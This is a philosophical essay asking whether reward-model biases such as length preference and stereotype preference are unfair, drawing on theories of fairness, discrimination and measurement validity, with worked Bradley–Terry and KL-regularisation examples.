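A supporter of Berker could reply that we call a coin biased only by comparison with a "fair" one, and "fair" is already a term of approval. They could add that engineers have given an old word a technical meaning, as physicists did with "work". This reply has some force, but the dispute matters less than it seems, because criticism need not be moral. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too high is a bad scale, though it wrongs nobody. A reward model with a length bias is a bad measure of quality in the same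 way. So even if Berker is right that "bias" always implies a fault, the fault may be one of accuracy. Length bias and stereotype preference could both be faults of this kind, with only stereotype preference also being morally wrong.

Antony's own view is that bad biases are bad because they operate in the wrong context. This fits length bias well, since a preference for detail is useful when a reader wants a full explanation and a nuisance when the reader wants one fact. It can also fit stereotypes. Expecting "she" after "nurse" might help software transcribe a noisy recording from a hospital ward, where there is a right answer about what the speaker said. In a reward model, the same expectation changes what the policy writes for everyone. But Antony's view doesn't explain what makes a context wrong, so we still need a standard.

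### When the word makes a demand

In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan and colleagues accept that the word "biased" can be purely descriptive, meaning only that an algorithm's predictions are more accurate for some classes than for others. But they argue that when people use the word to evaluate an algorithm morally, they normally also mean that this difference makes it wrong, at least in one respect, to use the algorithm on everyone alike. They are therefore making a moral demand that someone fix the algorithm, restrict it or compensate the people it affects.

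They argue that in some settings, including laws, official guidelines and activism, we may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. In these settings the speaker is trying to exert power over others, and pressing a demand that people can reasonably reject treats them as inferiors who must do as they are told. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if it would survive flawless reasoning by morally motivated people with equally good evidence.

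Muralidharan and colleagues' main example is a test for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Trained staff detect 90% of the serious cases. A new algorithm detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. All patients do better than before, but there is now a gap between the groups. Someone who thinks inequality is always bad in itself will find something wrong with the algorithm, while someone who thinks justice requires only that everybody gets good enough care may not. They conclude that a regulator should not call this algorithm biased. If it detected only 89% of cases in the first group, however, those patients would get worse care than the staff already provide, and using it on them would be unjust under every reasonable theory of justice.

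The requirement is controversial because it means that the least demanding reasonable theory always prevails in a public dispute. Muralidharan and colleagues respond that fewer theories are reasonable than we might expect, and argue, for example, that no reasonable theory can treat direct discrimination as entirely innocent. Another difficulty is that their requirement restrains the critic more than the developer, even though a company that deploys an algorithm also exercises power over people, often without asking whether they could reasonably object.

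Applying the argument to reward models shows differences between cases that are all called "bias". Bu and colleagues' ordinary reward model was far less accurate on "length-neutral" comparisons than on "length-sensitive" ones. That is a bias in the descriptive sense, but the classes consist of answers rather than people, so no moral demand follows. The BBQ question about the bombing has a correct answer, and a reward model that scores "the Muslim" highest gets it wrong in a way that few could reasonably defend. The nurse sentence has no correct pronoun, so a definition based on accuracy doesn't clearly apply. A regulator who demanded equal scores for the pronouns would also have to show that nobody could reasonably think the labour statistics justify a difference.

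Little of this restricts researchers. Muralidharan and colleagues exempt ordinary moral debate and an executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use. They also warn that listeners easily mistake the descriptive sense of "bias" for the moral one, so it is useful to name the standard even where the requirement doesn't apply.

### How a neutral bias becomes a moral one

Statistical and moral bias can be causally linked as well as coincide. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, shows how one can produce the other. The paper uses Friedman and Nissenbaum's earlier distinction between value-neutral bias and "bias of moral import", which they equate with unfair discrimination.

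Even a rule as neutral as alphabetical order can disadvantage an ethnic group. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes. The boards could not hire teachers fast enough, and the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian, so the delay fell largely on one ethnic group. Stinson also describes supervising a university exam in a hall for students at the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. The rule had sorted people by ethnicity there too, but it disadvantaged nobody because the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others.

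A bias toward length could also become morally important. A preference for longer answers about the tides treats nobody worse than anybody else. But suppose a school used the same reward model to grade essays, and pupils writing in their second language tended to write shorter ones. The bias in the scores would be the same, but it would now lower the marks of a particular group, just as the referee's mistake would hurt a particular team if only one team attacked.

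Developers can also create such a bias through the goal they choose. Many train a system to maximise average accuracy, which Stinson argues favours the majority. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons tends to do the same. If 90% of raters prefer one style of answer and 10% prefer another, the Bradley–Terry gap between the styles is about 2.2. With $\beta = 0.1$ as before, and a reference model that uses both styles equally, the optimal policy would use the majority's style almost every time. The other 10% may simply dislike bullet points, in which case they lose little. But if they are the raters who speak a minority dialect, that dialect would almost never appear in the answers.

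This can happen even when the data are accurate. When Britain cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, an algorithm assigned grades that depended heavily on each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever earned the top grade, the algorithm could not give it to any pupil there, however good. The fault was in using a fact about a school to set an individual's grade. Stinson does not blame the historical records, which covered every school. A reward model might make a similar mistake by using a fact about nurses in general to score a sentence about one nurse.

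Length bias and stereotype preference are therefore the same kind of thing in a broad sense, since both are systematic departures from a standard that someone could defend. But the defences differ. Suppose gender is correlated with a trait that matters for a job, and judging people by that trait would be fine, but nobody can measure it. Danks and London leave open whether an employer may use gender instead. If we ask the same question about length as a stand-in for the care that went into an answer, we only need to find out how well length tracks care. With gender, some people would object even if the correlation were very strong, and they would have to explain why.

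## What makes a bias unfair, and who could be wronged?

The usual explanation is that judging people by their gender can wrong them, whereas using length as a measure of care wrongs nobody. But philosophers disagree about what that wrong is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sophia Moreau's remark, made as recently as 2010, that few philosophers had written about discrimination. Work on how to divide goods fairly is older, and it is closest to the idea that a reward model allocates scores unfairly.

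### Fairness and claims

John Broome's theory of fairness, which dates from the 1980s, applies when several people have claims to something that someone has to divide. Not every reason for giving a person something is a claim. Broome calls claims "duties owed to the candidate herself". Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. Hardly anyone owes that person an onion, but a neighbour the person has helped might. Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, and fairness requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength.

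Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate this with a debtor, Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong because he promised to repay both, so he should repay the same percentage of each. The last column of the table is a calculation added to their example. It applies Jain's index, the measure of equality from network engineering, to the fraction of each debt repaid.

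| Romeo pays Abram and Benvolio | Abram's claim satisfied | Benvolio's claim satisfied | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 5 and 15 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| 20 and 20 | 100% | 33% | 0.8 |

The second row is correct even though Romeo keeps half of his money, because fairness in Broome's sense is purely comparative. Even paying nobody would be perfectly fair. Paying creditors what they are owed is a separate moral requirement.

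The index matches Broome's theory in all three rows when it includes the correction for unequal rights that Jain and colleagues recommended. This counts in favour of Ouyang and colleagues, because the mathematics they borrowed can express a moral idea of fairness. But Broome's theory also requires that someone owe the recipients something, and the index has no such condition.

Some goods can't be divided. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair course is to give it to neither, but that would waste it. Broome recommends a lottery, which at least gives both the same chance. Castro extends the idea to machine learning in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*. A lottery for a kidney is unfair if the result depends on something that gives no one a claim to it, such as having friends at the hospital. To check, we can ask whether a patient who lost would have won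 with friends there.

Wang and colleagues asked their trained policies who should get priority for a kidney transplant. Patients have claims to treatment, and race isn't normally a basis for one, so a policy whose decision changes with the patient's race is unfair on this account. Castro adds that race or gender could sometimes be relevant to a claim, so taking them into account isn't automatically unfair.

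### Answers, people, raters and users

In the allocation proposal, the recipients are answers, or comparisons between answers. But an answer has no needs or rights, and nobody can owe it gratitude. An answer about the tides is no worse off with a score of 1.2 than with a score of 2.2.

We often say that an essay deserved a better mark, and if a pupil wrote it, the teacher owes that mark to the pupil. When a language model generates two answers during training, there is usually nobody who is owed a score. Saying that the answers merit equal scores then means only that equal scores would be correct.

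The people a text describes are better candidates. Women, men and nurses all have an interest in how a widely used system portrays them, but it is hard to say what they have claims to. Piller raises a similar difficulty about scarce medical resources. The young have stronger claims than the old if the claim is to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if the claim is to medical attention. Likewise, nurses might have a claim to appear in proportion to their numbers, or men and women might have equal claims to appear in any job. Broome's theory is compatible with either view, so it doesn't settle which to accept.

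Perhaps nobody has a claim to a share of the pronouns. A man who works as a nurse could object to a system that always calls nurses "she", even if he doesn't want "he" to appear in a fixed share of the sentences. His objection would then be about something other than how the pronouns are divided.

If a length bias pads every user's answers equally, it is perfectly fair to users in Broome's comparative sense. Wintein and Heilmann, like several philosophers before them, think that fairness also has an absolute side. On their view, if Romeo owes Abram 20 and pays him only 10, he treats Abram unfairly, whatever anyone else gets. Similarly, if a company has promised its customers concise answers, padding them is unfair to every customer, even though it treats them all alike. Without such a promise, padding seems to be just a defect in the product.

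In *On Fairness and Claims*, Tomlin (2012) argues that Broome's theory can't guide the distribution of goods that nobody is owed. In one example, a divorced father leaves his younger daughter out of a trip to the zoo. She may have had no claim to a trip, yet he seems to wrong her in a way that he doesn't wrong the girl next door, who also stays at home. If Tomlin is right, a company that offers a free chatbot could treat users unfairly by giving some of them worse answers, even if it owed none of them an answer. But this doesn't support treating answers as claimants, because the daughter is a person who can be wronged.

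Raters might have claims because they did the work. In Wintein and Heilmann's example, Anna spent one day a week on a joint project and Beta spent three, so their fair shares of its value of 20 are 5 and 15. It doesn't follow that a rater who made three times as many comparisons should have three times as much influence on a chatbot. If the company paid the raters for their time, it probably owes them nothing more for that work, and hours worked seem a poor basis for deciding how a system should address everyone else. But a company that invited people to help shape its chatbot and then discarded some of their views would owe those people an explanation.

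### "Fair" as a technical term

Ouyang and colleagues could reply that none of this concerns them, because they explicitly took "fairness" from resource allocation. The word already has several everyday senses. Hooker's *Fairness* (2005) discusses two popular conceptions besides Broome's. One identifies fairness with applying rules equally and impartially, so a reward model that adds the same bonus for length to every answer is entirely fair. The other identifies fairness with moral rightness, all things considered, so any wrong at all would be unfair. Given this variety, it seems pedantic to deny engineers another sense, especially one defined by a formula.

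The reply defends the mathematics well, since engineers can talk about fair shares of a network without making any moral claim. But the recipients on a network usually stand in for people. When one connection gets too little capacity, somebody's call breaks up, and Jain and colleagues' examples involve paying consumers and people sharing 20 dollars. A low index on a network is therefore some reason to suspect that a person has a complaint, but it gives no such reason when the recipients are long and short answers.

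The technical use of "fairness" is harmless until it covers both length bias and gender bias. Readers may then think that padding is morally wrong or, worse, that a high fairness score means the stereotypes are gone. Calling the quantity "evenness" would avoid both mistakes without changing the method.

### What makes discrimination wrong?

A law that refuses driving licences to children under 16 and a law that makes black passengers sit at the back of the bus both sort people by a trait. Hellman, in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, argues that the usual explanations, such as prejudice, stereotypes or a disregard for merit, don't adequately explain why only the second is wrong. On Hellman's view, a distinction is wrong when it demeans people, which roughly means that it treats them as having lower worth and comes from someone with enough power to put them down. Whether it demeans them depends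 on what the act means in its society, whatever the person doing it intended.

Padding an answer about the tides demeans nobody. The stereotypes in the tests vary much more in whether they demean anyone. Naming the Muslim as the likely bomber is demeaning on almost any reading, and so is assuming that a Hispanic professor entered the country illegally. But nursing is a respected profession, and a single sentence about a female nurse insults no one. A story in which every doctor is "he" and every nurse is "she" is a harder case, because the pairing may express an old ranking of men above women. Hellman's account therefore separates demeaning stereotypes from harmless ones, while StereoSet counts them all as the same fault.

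Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, holds that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it manifests disrespect for someone's personhood, and that respect involves attention to people's equality and autonomy. A reward model presumably has no attitudes towards anybody, so any disrespect would have to come from the people who make or use it. A rater might mark down stories about female engineers out of contempt. A developer might discover that a model marks down such stories and release it anyway to save a week's work.

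Two companies could therefore deploy identical reward models, and only the one that knew about the fault and didn't care would have acted disrespectfully. That seems right for deciding whom to blame, but less satisfactory for deciding whether readers have a complaint, since they would see the same text from both companies.

In *Born Free and Equal?*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues instead that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong primarily because of its harmful effects. Hellman (2014), reviewing the book, calls this argument provocative. Lippert-Rasmussen connects discrimination with socially salient groups, meaning groups such as a sex or an ethnicity where membership affects how people are treated in many settings. People who prefer short answers aren't such a group, so an ordinary length bias doesn't discriminate against them in this sense, even if it annoys them.

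This makes the moral question partly empirical. In Cai and colleagues' video generators, training with the reward slightly raised the share of men in the videos, which was already large. If unfairness depends on harm, we need to know whether that small rise left anyone worse off, and we can't learn that from the videos alone. The existing imbalance might be much more harmful, but the reward didn't cause it.

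*Is Discrimination Harmful?* argues that harm-based accounts of wrongful discrimination depend on controversial metaphysics. If a discriminatory act kills its victim, explaining the wrong as a harm requires saying how the dead person is worse off. Yet we can see that the killing was wrongful discrimination without settling the metaphysics of death. The paper argues that accounts based on mental states or on objective meaning avoid this problem. Defenders of the harm account could accept the metaphysics, since most people already believe that death is bad for those who die.

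In *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, Moreau lists three ways discrimination can wrong people. It can unfairly subordinate them, infringe their right to deliberative freedom, or deny them basic goods. Each is a way of failing to treat someone as an equal, and each is enough to make discrimination wrong. Deliberative freedom is, roughly, the freedom to decide how to live without always having to consider what others will make of one's sex or race. If the engineers in thousands of a chatbot's stories are nearly always men, a girl who likes machines may come to think she has to weigh her gender when she chooses a career, though a single story wouldn't have that effect.

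Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, objected that unfair subordination seems to provide much of the explanation in this supposedly pluralist theory. Moreau replied that the three wrongs all stem from a failure to treat people as equals, but that they aren't all forms of subordination. For example, men are not, as a group, subordinate to women, so a theory that relied on subordination would have trouble explaining what is wrong with always calling nurses "she". But a man who wants to become a nurse may still have to reckon with other people's surprise, and deliberative freedom can account for that.

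### Harmful portrayals and harmful decisions

Computer scientists usually discuss these questions in terms of two kinds of harm, which Kate Crawford of Microsoft described in a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) uses definitions from Barocas and colleagues, in which an allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a social group of an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan. A representational harm occurs when a system's outputs affect what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society. For example, an image search for "doctor" might return more men than women.

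The nurse sentence is a potential representational harm. Nobody gains or loses a job because of the pronoun, so the idea of unfair allocation fits this case much less well than it fits the transplant question. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* notes that language systems are not typically used to allocate opportunities or resources, but Wang and colleagues' questions show what could happen if they were.

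Representational harms can lead to allocative ones. Someone who has read many stories about male engineers may be slower to hire a woman. But *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) points out that representational harms can also be damaging in their own right, and cites work on stereotypes as "controlling images" that help to justify oppression. Some of these harms are easy to miss, and they can occur even in a text where every sentence is true. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) gives the example of a text that refers to "women doctors" as if a doctor were otherwise not a woman.

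Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, use a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin to separate what a system does from the harm that results. An illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning someone, and a perlocutionary effect is what happens as a result, such as the listener becoming frightened. Stereotyping by a language system is an illocutionary act, and the representational harm is its perlocutionary effect.

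A reward model gives its scores to a training program rather than to readers. Its preference for "she" in sentences about nurses can cause representational harm only if a policy learns the preference and the policy's text affects readers. StereoSet can therefore show that a reward model favors stereotypes, but it doesn't measure whether anyone is harmed.

### What is wrong with an accurate stereotype?

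In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly argues that we should give up the idea that stereotypes are wrong because they are false, although this is often one of the first reasons people mention. Most nurses are women, for example, so anyone who objects to using that generalisation needs a different reason.

Another common complaint is that stereotypes fail to treat people as individuals. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly considers the theory that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails in this way, and finds the theory inadequate on every interpretation. One difficulty is that harmless generalisations are common. For example, a doctor who asks a 70-year-old about hearing loss is relying on a fact about old people in general.

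Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, offers a more careful version. Treating people as individuals, on this account, means respecting a morally important property they have as persons, which Eidelson explains in terms of autonomy. This doesn't rule out generalising. An employer might look at statistics about a group, for example, but would also have to take seriously what the applicant has chosen to do with her life.

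The test sentence about the nurse fits neither version, because the nurse is invented and nobody can fail to treat an invented character as an individual. The complaint makes more sense if a user asks for help writing to a nurse at the local hospital and the system assumes that the nurse is a woman. The assumption may then be wrong about a real person, to whom someone may owe more attention.

Such an assumption might wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu describes a conference dinner at which a diner named Jim mistakes another guest for a waiter and asks why his water hasn't arrived. If nearly everyone else of the guest's race in the restaurant did work there, Jim's guess would have been reasonable, but the guest would still have cause to feel wronged. Basu suggests more generally that, except in special circumstances, we owe it to each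 other not to form beliefs that objectify or dehumanise, and to see others as persons and not as things.

Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, defend the broader claim that we can wrong people by what we believe about them. They compare such wrongs with the hurt we feel when those we love believe the worst about us. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the idea. It argues that breaking a rule of good reasoning usually isn't like breaking a promise, because the bad reasoner typically owes nobody an apology. A sceptic could add that Jim's question, not his belief, hurts the guest, and that he would have wronged no one if he had kept his mistake to himself. Beeghly, in *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, disagrees and argues that we can discriminate against people in thought even if we keep our views to ourselves.

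Even if beliefs can wrong people, reward scores probably can't. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that beliefs can wrong people but credences, or degrees of confidence, can't, partly because forming a belief closes an inquiry and adjusting one's confidence doesn't. If a reward model has anything like an opinion about the nurse, a slightly higher score for "she" is more like a credence. The policy has to write one pronoun, which is all a reader sees, but it may not have beliefs either. Basu's argument therefore applies more directly to people who, after reading enough of the policy's text, come to assume that the nurse they are about to meet is a woman.

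Beeghly's view has become more pluralistic. *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping* draws on testimony from contributors to *This Bridge Called My Back*, a 1981 anthology centred on queer, working-class women of colour, and concludes that stereotyping is wrongful when it is disrespectful or harmful. The publisher's description of Beeghly's later book, *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, says that the wrongs can't be reduced to two or three, and calls wrongful stereotyping "a messy normative kind" marked by clusters of wrong-making properties. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, likewise describes the wrongs in Beeghly's account as many and diverse.

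If this is right, we can't use a single test to identify which stereotypes in a reward model are unfair. An open-ended list of wrongs also gives us no simple rule for excluding length bias. The best reason to exclude it is probably that disrespect and harm, the wrongs Beeghly began with, both happen to people.

### When would a preference for length be unfair?

In the earlier example, a school grades essays with a length-biased reward model, and its pupils who write in a second language tend to write shorter essays. The scores now matter to people. The table shows what would have to be true, on each account, for the bias to be unfair or to be wrongful discrimination.

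| Account | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Broome | Pupils have claims to marks that reflect the quality of their work, and length in itself grounds no such claim |
| Hellman | Marking down short essays treats some pupils as having lower worth |
| Eidelson | Someone responsible shows disrespect for the pupils, for example by ignoring evidence of whom the system marks down |
| Lippert-Rasmussen | The marks leave members of a socially salient group worse off |
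| Moreau | The marks help to subordinate a group, limit its members' deliberative freedom or deny them a basic good |

Broome's condition is the easiest to meet, and it doesn't mention groups. If a native speaker who writes tersely and a pupil who writes in a second language produce equally good essays and lose the same number of marks, they have the same complaint. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, only the second-language pupil is a plausible victim of discrimination, because terse writers are not a socially salient group. The two accounts needn't contradict each other, since one concerns fairness and the other discrimination, but a school would focus on different pupils depending on which account it used.

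They also differ over the remedy. The school could add a fixed number of marks to every second-language pupil's essay, so that the average error was the same in both groups. This might remove the group's disadvantage, but the terse native speaker would gain nothing, and a second-language pupil who already wrote at length would get unearned marks. Castro makes the related point that a group's error rate is not each member's chance of an error, because a system of this kind always gives the same output for the same input. It is more useful to ask whether a particular pupil would have got a higher mark by padding the essay.

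Hellman's condition is harder to meet, since deducting marks for brevity doesn't obviously express anything about anyone's worth. Whether Eidelson's is met depends on what the school knows and how it responds. Moreau's account fits better, because it includes practices that look neutral. In Moreau's example, a promotion test disadvantages certain racial minorities because they lack the experiences or background that the test assumes. A grader that expects the fluency of a native speaker could similarly disadvantage pupils who learned the language late.

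A length bias might also be wrong without affecting any recognised group. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary decisions by algorithms aren't normally a moral concern in themselves. If one teacher has an irrational dislike of short essays, a terse pupil is unlucky but will have other teachers. Arbitrariness becomes a moral concern when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, makes decisions in many places, because the same person may then lose out everywhere. The moral problem is the loss of opportunity, which would be just as serious if the system marked down short essays for no reason at all.

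Reward models only partly meet the conditions for this argument. Some share preference data, and the popular ones are free to download, so the same preference could appear in many products. But not all reward models favour length, so a terse pupil might do badly with one grader and well with another, much as with human teachers.

The conditions are harder to meet in most uses of a chatbot, which don't involve marks or university places. But suppose blind users listen to answers through screen readers and can't skim past the padding as easily as sighted users can. The same 90 superfluous words then take up more of their time. Moreau argues that a practice can mark people as inferior by making their needs invisible, and a developer who never considered how blind users read might be guilty of this. Lippert-Rasmussen's account would require evidence that the delay leaves them worse off. On Eidelson's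 account, it would matter whether the developer had overlooked these users or had heard their complaints and decided they weren't worth addressing.

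## Can a reward model match its raters and still be unfair?

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers that serve the user equally well, except that one relies on a stereotype. Seventy prefer the stereotyped answer and 30 prefer the other. They all understood the task, paid attention and would choose the same way next week. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly predicts that a rater will pick the stereotyped answer 70% of the time, so in the Bradley–Terry model the gap between the two scores is

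$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85$$

A reward model that learns this gap has made no statistical error, because the learned reward matches the rater preference exactly. But if favouring the stereotype is unfair, the learned reward is still unfair. This is the main argument for treating reward misspecification and unfairness as separate problems.

Collecting more data from the same pool of raters will not remove the prejudice. If the 100 raters are a random sample from a larger pool, a 95% confidence interval for the pool's share runs from about 61% to 79%. With 10,000 raters and the same split, it runs from about 69% to 71%. The extra raters only make the developer more certain that the prejudice is there. By contrast, if the reward model had learned to score long answers higher than its raters would, comparisons in which they chose the shorter answer would help to correct it.

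### What did training add?

The raters are not responsible for everything the policy does. In the closed form for the optimal policy, the log-odds of the stereotyped answer $s$ against the neutral answer $n$ are a sum of two parts:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(n)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(n)} + \frac{0.85}{\beta}$$

The first part comes from the reference model. The second combines the raters' preference with the KL weight $\beta$, which the developer sets. The table shows how often the policy gives the stereotyped answer, assuming it always gives one of the two answers.

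| $\beta$ | Reference model gives it 50% of the time | Reference model gives it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.998% |

A policy that starts from an even split between the two answers reproduces the raters' 70–30 division when $\beta=1$. When $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds in favor of the majority's answer are 8.47. The raters' split accounts for 0.85 of that, and the developer's choice of $\beta$ accounts for the rest. The answer that 30 raters preferred now appears about once in 4,800 replies, though nobody asked the other 70 whether they wanted it to be that rare.

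This sharpening is a mistake if the developer wants the policy to reflect the range of opinion, but not if the aim is to give every user the more popular answer. It may also make the unfairness worse, since a stereotype that appears in nearly every story limits people more than one that appears in most of them. But undoing the sharpening wouldn't remove the unfairness, because the policy would still give the stereotyped answer 70% of the time.

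### Could the target absorb the problem?

Someone who wants a single category can object that the model's reward should be compared with the justified reward, not with the raters' judgments, which were only a means of finding it. If favouring the stereotype is unfair, the justified reward doesn't favour it, and the gap should be 0. The gap is 0.85, so the reward is misspecified by definition, just as it would be if it gave 0.85 extra points for padding.

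The objection is valid, and it is useful against developers who defend a reward model by pointing out that it agrees with the raters. But it treats unfairness and misspecification as one problem only by building a moral judgment into the target. Somebody must already have decided that the stereotype deserves no credit to know that the gap should be 0. A person who thinks the labour statistics justify preferring "she" after "nurse" will choose a different target, and calling the reward misspecified doesn't support either choice. Any wrong could be described as a misspecification in this way. For example, a burglar's goals differ from the goals a burglar ought to have, but that difference doesn't explain why burglary is wrong.

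The usual definition of misspecification also refers to the reward the designers intended, and designers can intend something unfair. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to repeat stereotypes, hires raters who enjoy them, and gets the reward it wanted. The reward matches the company's intentions but is still unfair. To call it misspecified, we have to judge it against what the designers should have intended, which makes the claim a moral criticism of them.

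### An inaccurate record or an unjust world?

Research on algorithmic fairness had drawn similar distinctions before anyone applied them to reward models. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) divides "biased data" into statistical bias and societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it is. For example, courts have no record of whether defendants they never released would have reoffended, and arrest records overstate the crimes of groups whom the police arrest more readily. Societal bias means that the data reflect objectionable social structures, even if the data are accurate.

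They then suppose that we could measure crime perfectly. The data would be free of statistical bias but still biased in the normative sense, because crime rates reflect an unjust society, including its decisions about what to define as a crime.

The 70 raters' preferences are like crime data with no measurement error. The data would be statistically biased if the raters all came from one town and the chatbot's users lived elsewhere, or if the form had forced indifferent people to choose. A developer could fix both problems and still find that the typical user likes the stereotype.

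Mitchell and colleagues also give examples of people setting accurate information aside for moral reasons. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, although it still happened. A developer who removes a prejudice that raters sincerely hold from a reward model does something similar. This may well be right, but it doesn't make the model a more accurate record of what raters prefer.

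Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, draw the line in a different place. They distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities on which we would like to base a decision, from the observed space, which contains what we can measure. A college might care about applicants' grit but have only their answers to a survey about it. The decisions themselves form a third space. A procedure $f$ is fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive decisions that are close together:

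$$d_P(x,y)\le\epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d_O(f(x),f(y))\le\epsilon'$$

Here $d_P$ is the distance between two people, $d_O$ is the distance between their decisions, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are small tolerances.

Nobody can see the construct space, so a college can't check this directly and has to rely on one of two assumptions. The data can't show which is true. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements roughly preserve the true distances between people. The college can then be fair by treating applicants with similar measurements similarly, provided its decisions can vary by degrees, since any cut-off separates some applicants who are nearly identical. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups such as races or sexes hardly differ in the qualities that matter, so any large difference in their measurements is a distortion. Equalising results between groups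 then avoids discrimination, but if the groups do differ, it can discriminate against the one that is better at the task.

These definitions concern people, but they can also be applied to answers. Two equally good answers are at the same point in the construct space, but the raters' choices place them 0.85 apart, and a reward model that matches its raters reproduces that distance in its scores. On this view the raters' choices are a bad measurement of quality, whereas for Mitchell and colleagues the same choices could be good data about an unjust world. The two descriptions are compatible because the 70–30 split is accurate if the developer wanted to learn what people like, but not if the developer was using those preferences to find out which answer is better.

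Padding fits this description equally well, since a padded answer and a concise one can be equally good even when raters choose one far more often. Structural bias would separate the two faults. Friedler and colleagues define it as a measurement process that distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. Their example is research suggesting that the verbal questions of the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African-American students. The groups in this definition are groups of people, so length bias would count as structural bias only if it tracked membership in such a group.

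### Accurate measurements of unequal lives

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, think that the construct space combines the potential people are born with and the abilities they have developed by the time someone assesses them. They call whatever makes the two differ "life's bias", and keep "measurement bias" for distortions in the assessment. Suppose records show that women repay loans less reliably than men. Lenders may have let men pay late without recording it, which is measurement bias. Or more women may be raising children alone and really find it harder to repay, which is life's bias.

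Life's bias need not be unjust. On some views, parents who read to their children at bedtime do nothing unjust, even if the children gain an advantage. The proposal differs here from that of Mitchell and colleagues, who define societal bias as objectionable. It also fits the nurse example, where the figure of 90% women may be accurate. Someone who objects to a reward based on that figure has to say what was wrong with the process that produced it, or why even a fair process would not justify the reward.

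Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject the natural rule that results should be equalised between groups if and only if the groups have equal potential and their results differ because of measurement bias or an unjust life's bias. In the first, discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its children will be born with a painful disorder. A perfect test identifies the affected pregnancies, and a treatment prevents the disorder but causes migraines. Equalising treatment rates between the groups would leave some children with the disorder or give others migraines needlessly. In the second, rescuers send drones to a flooded region where one group lives mainly in the crowded city and the other mainly in the suburbs. Sending nearly all the drones to the city would save the most lives, but it seems unfair to give people in the suburbs almost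 no chance, even if no injustice led them to live there. The researchers admit that the second case is less robust.

Knowing how a difference between groups arose isn't enough to decide whether a reward should ignore it. An answer that advises doctors to test one group more often can deserve the higher score even if a past injustice is the reason the advice is correct.

### Measuring a good answer

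In a third framework, both faults are failures of measurement. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start by noting that computer systems often deal with things nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Social scientists call these constructs and infer them from things they can observe. A measure of a construct should be reliable, giving similar results on similar occasions. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a test-based measure one year and 96 the next, though the quality of their teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. A measure should also be valid, meaning roughly that it measures what it is supposed to. Validity comes in several kinds and degrees.

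A reward model's score is a measure of how good an answer is. The last two columns of the table apply four of Jacobs and Wallach's kinds of validity to the two faults.

| Validity | What it requires | Length bias | Stereotype preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The measure covers all of the construct and nothing else | Gives credit for words that add nothing | May leave out whether an answer treats people as equals |
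| Discriminant | The measure doesn't pick up some other construct | Tracks length more closely than quality does | Tracks how familiar a portrayal is |
| Predictive | The measure predicts things that should go with the construct | Padded answers don't leave readers better informed | May predict readers' approval very well |
| Consequential | Using the measure has acceptable results | Wastes time | Can lower a group's standing |

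Researchers have recently begun to ask such questions about AI raters and reward models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's list to examine language models that act as judges. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) tests something close to predictive validity, using plans meant to help people solve mathematics problems and answer trivia questions. Reward models often agreed more than 80% of the time about which plans were helpful, probably because they had similar training data. But preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped, measured by either users' accuracy or their speed. Jacobs and Wallach had warned that agreement between measures gives false security if nobody has validated any of them.

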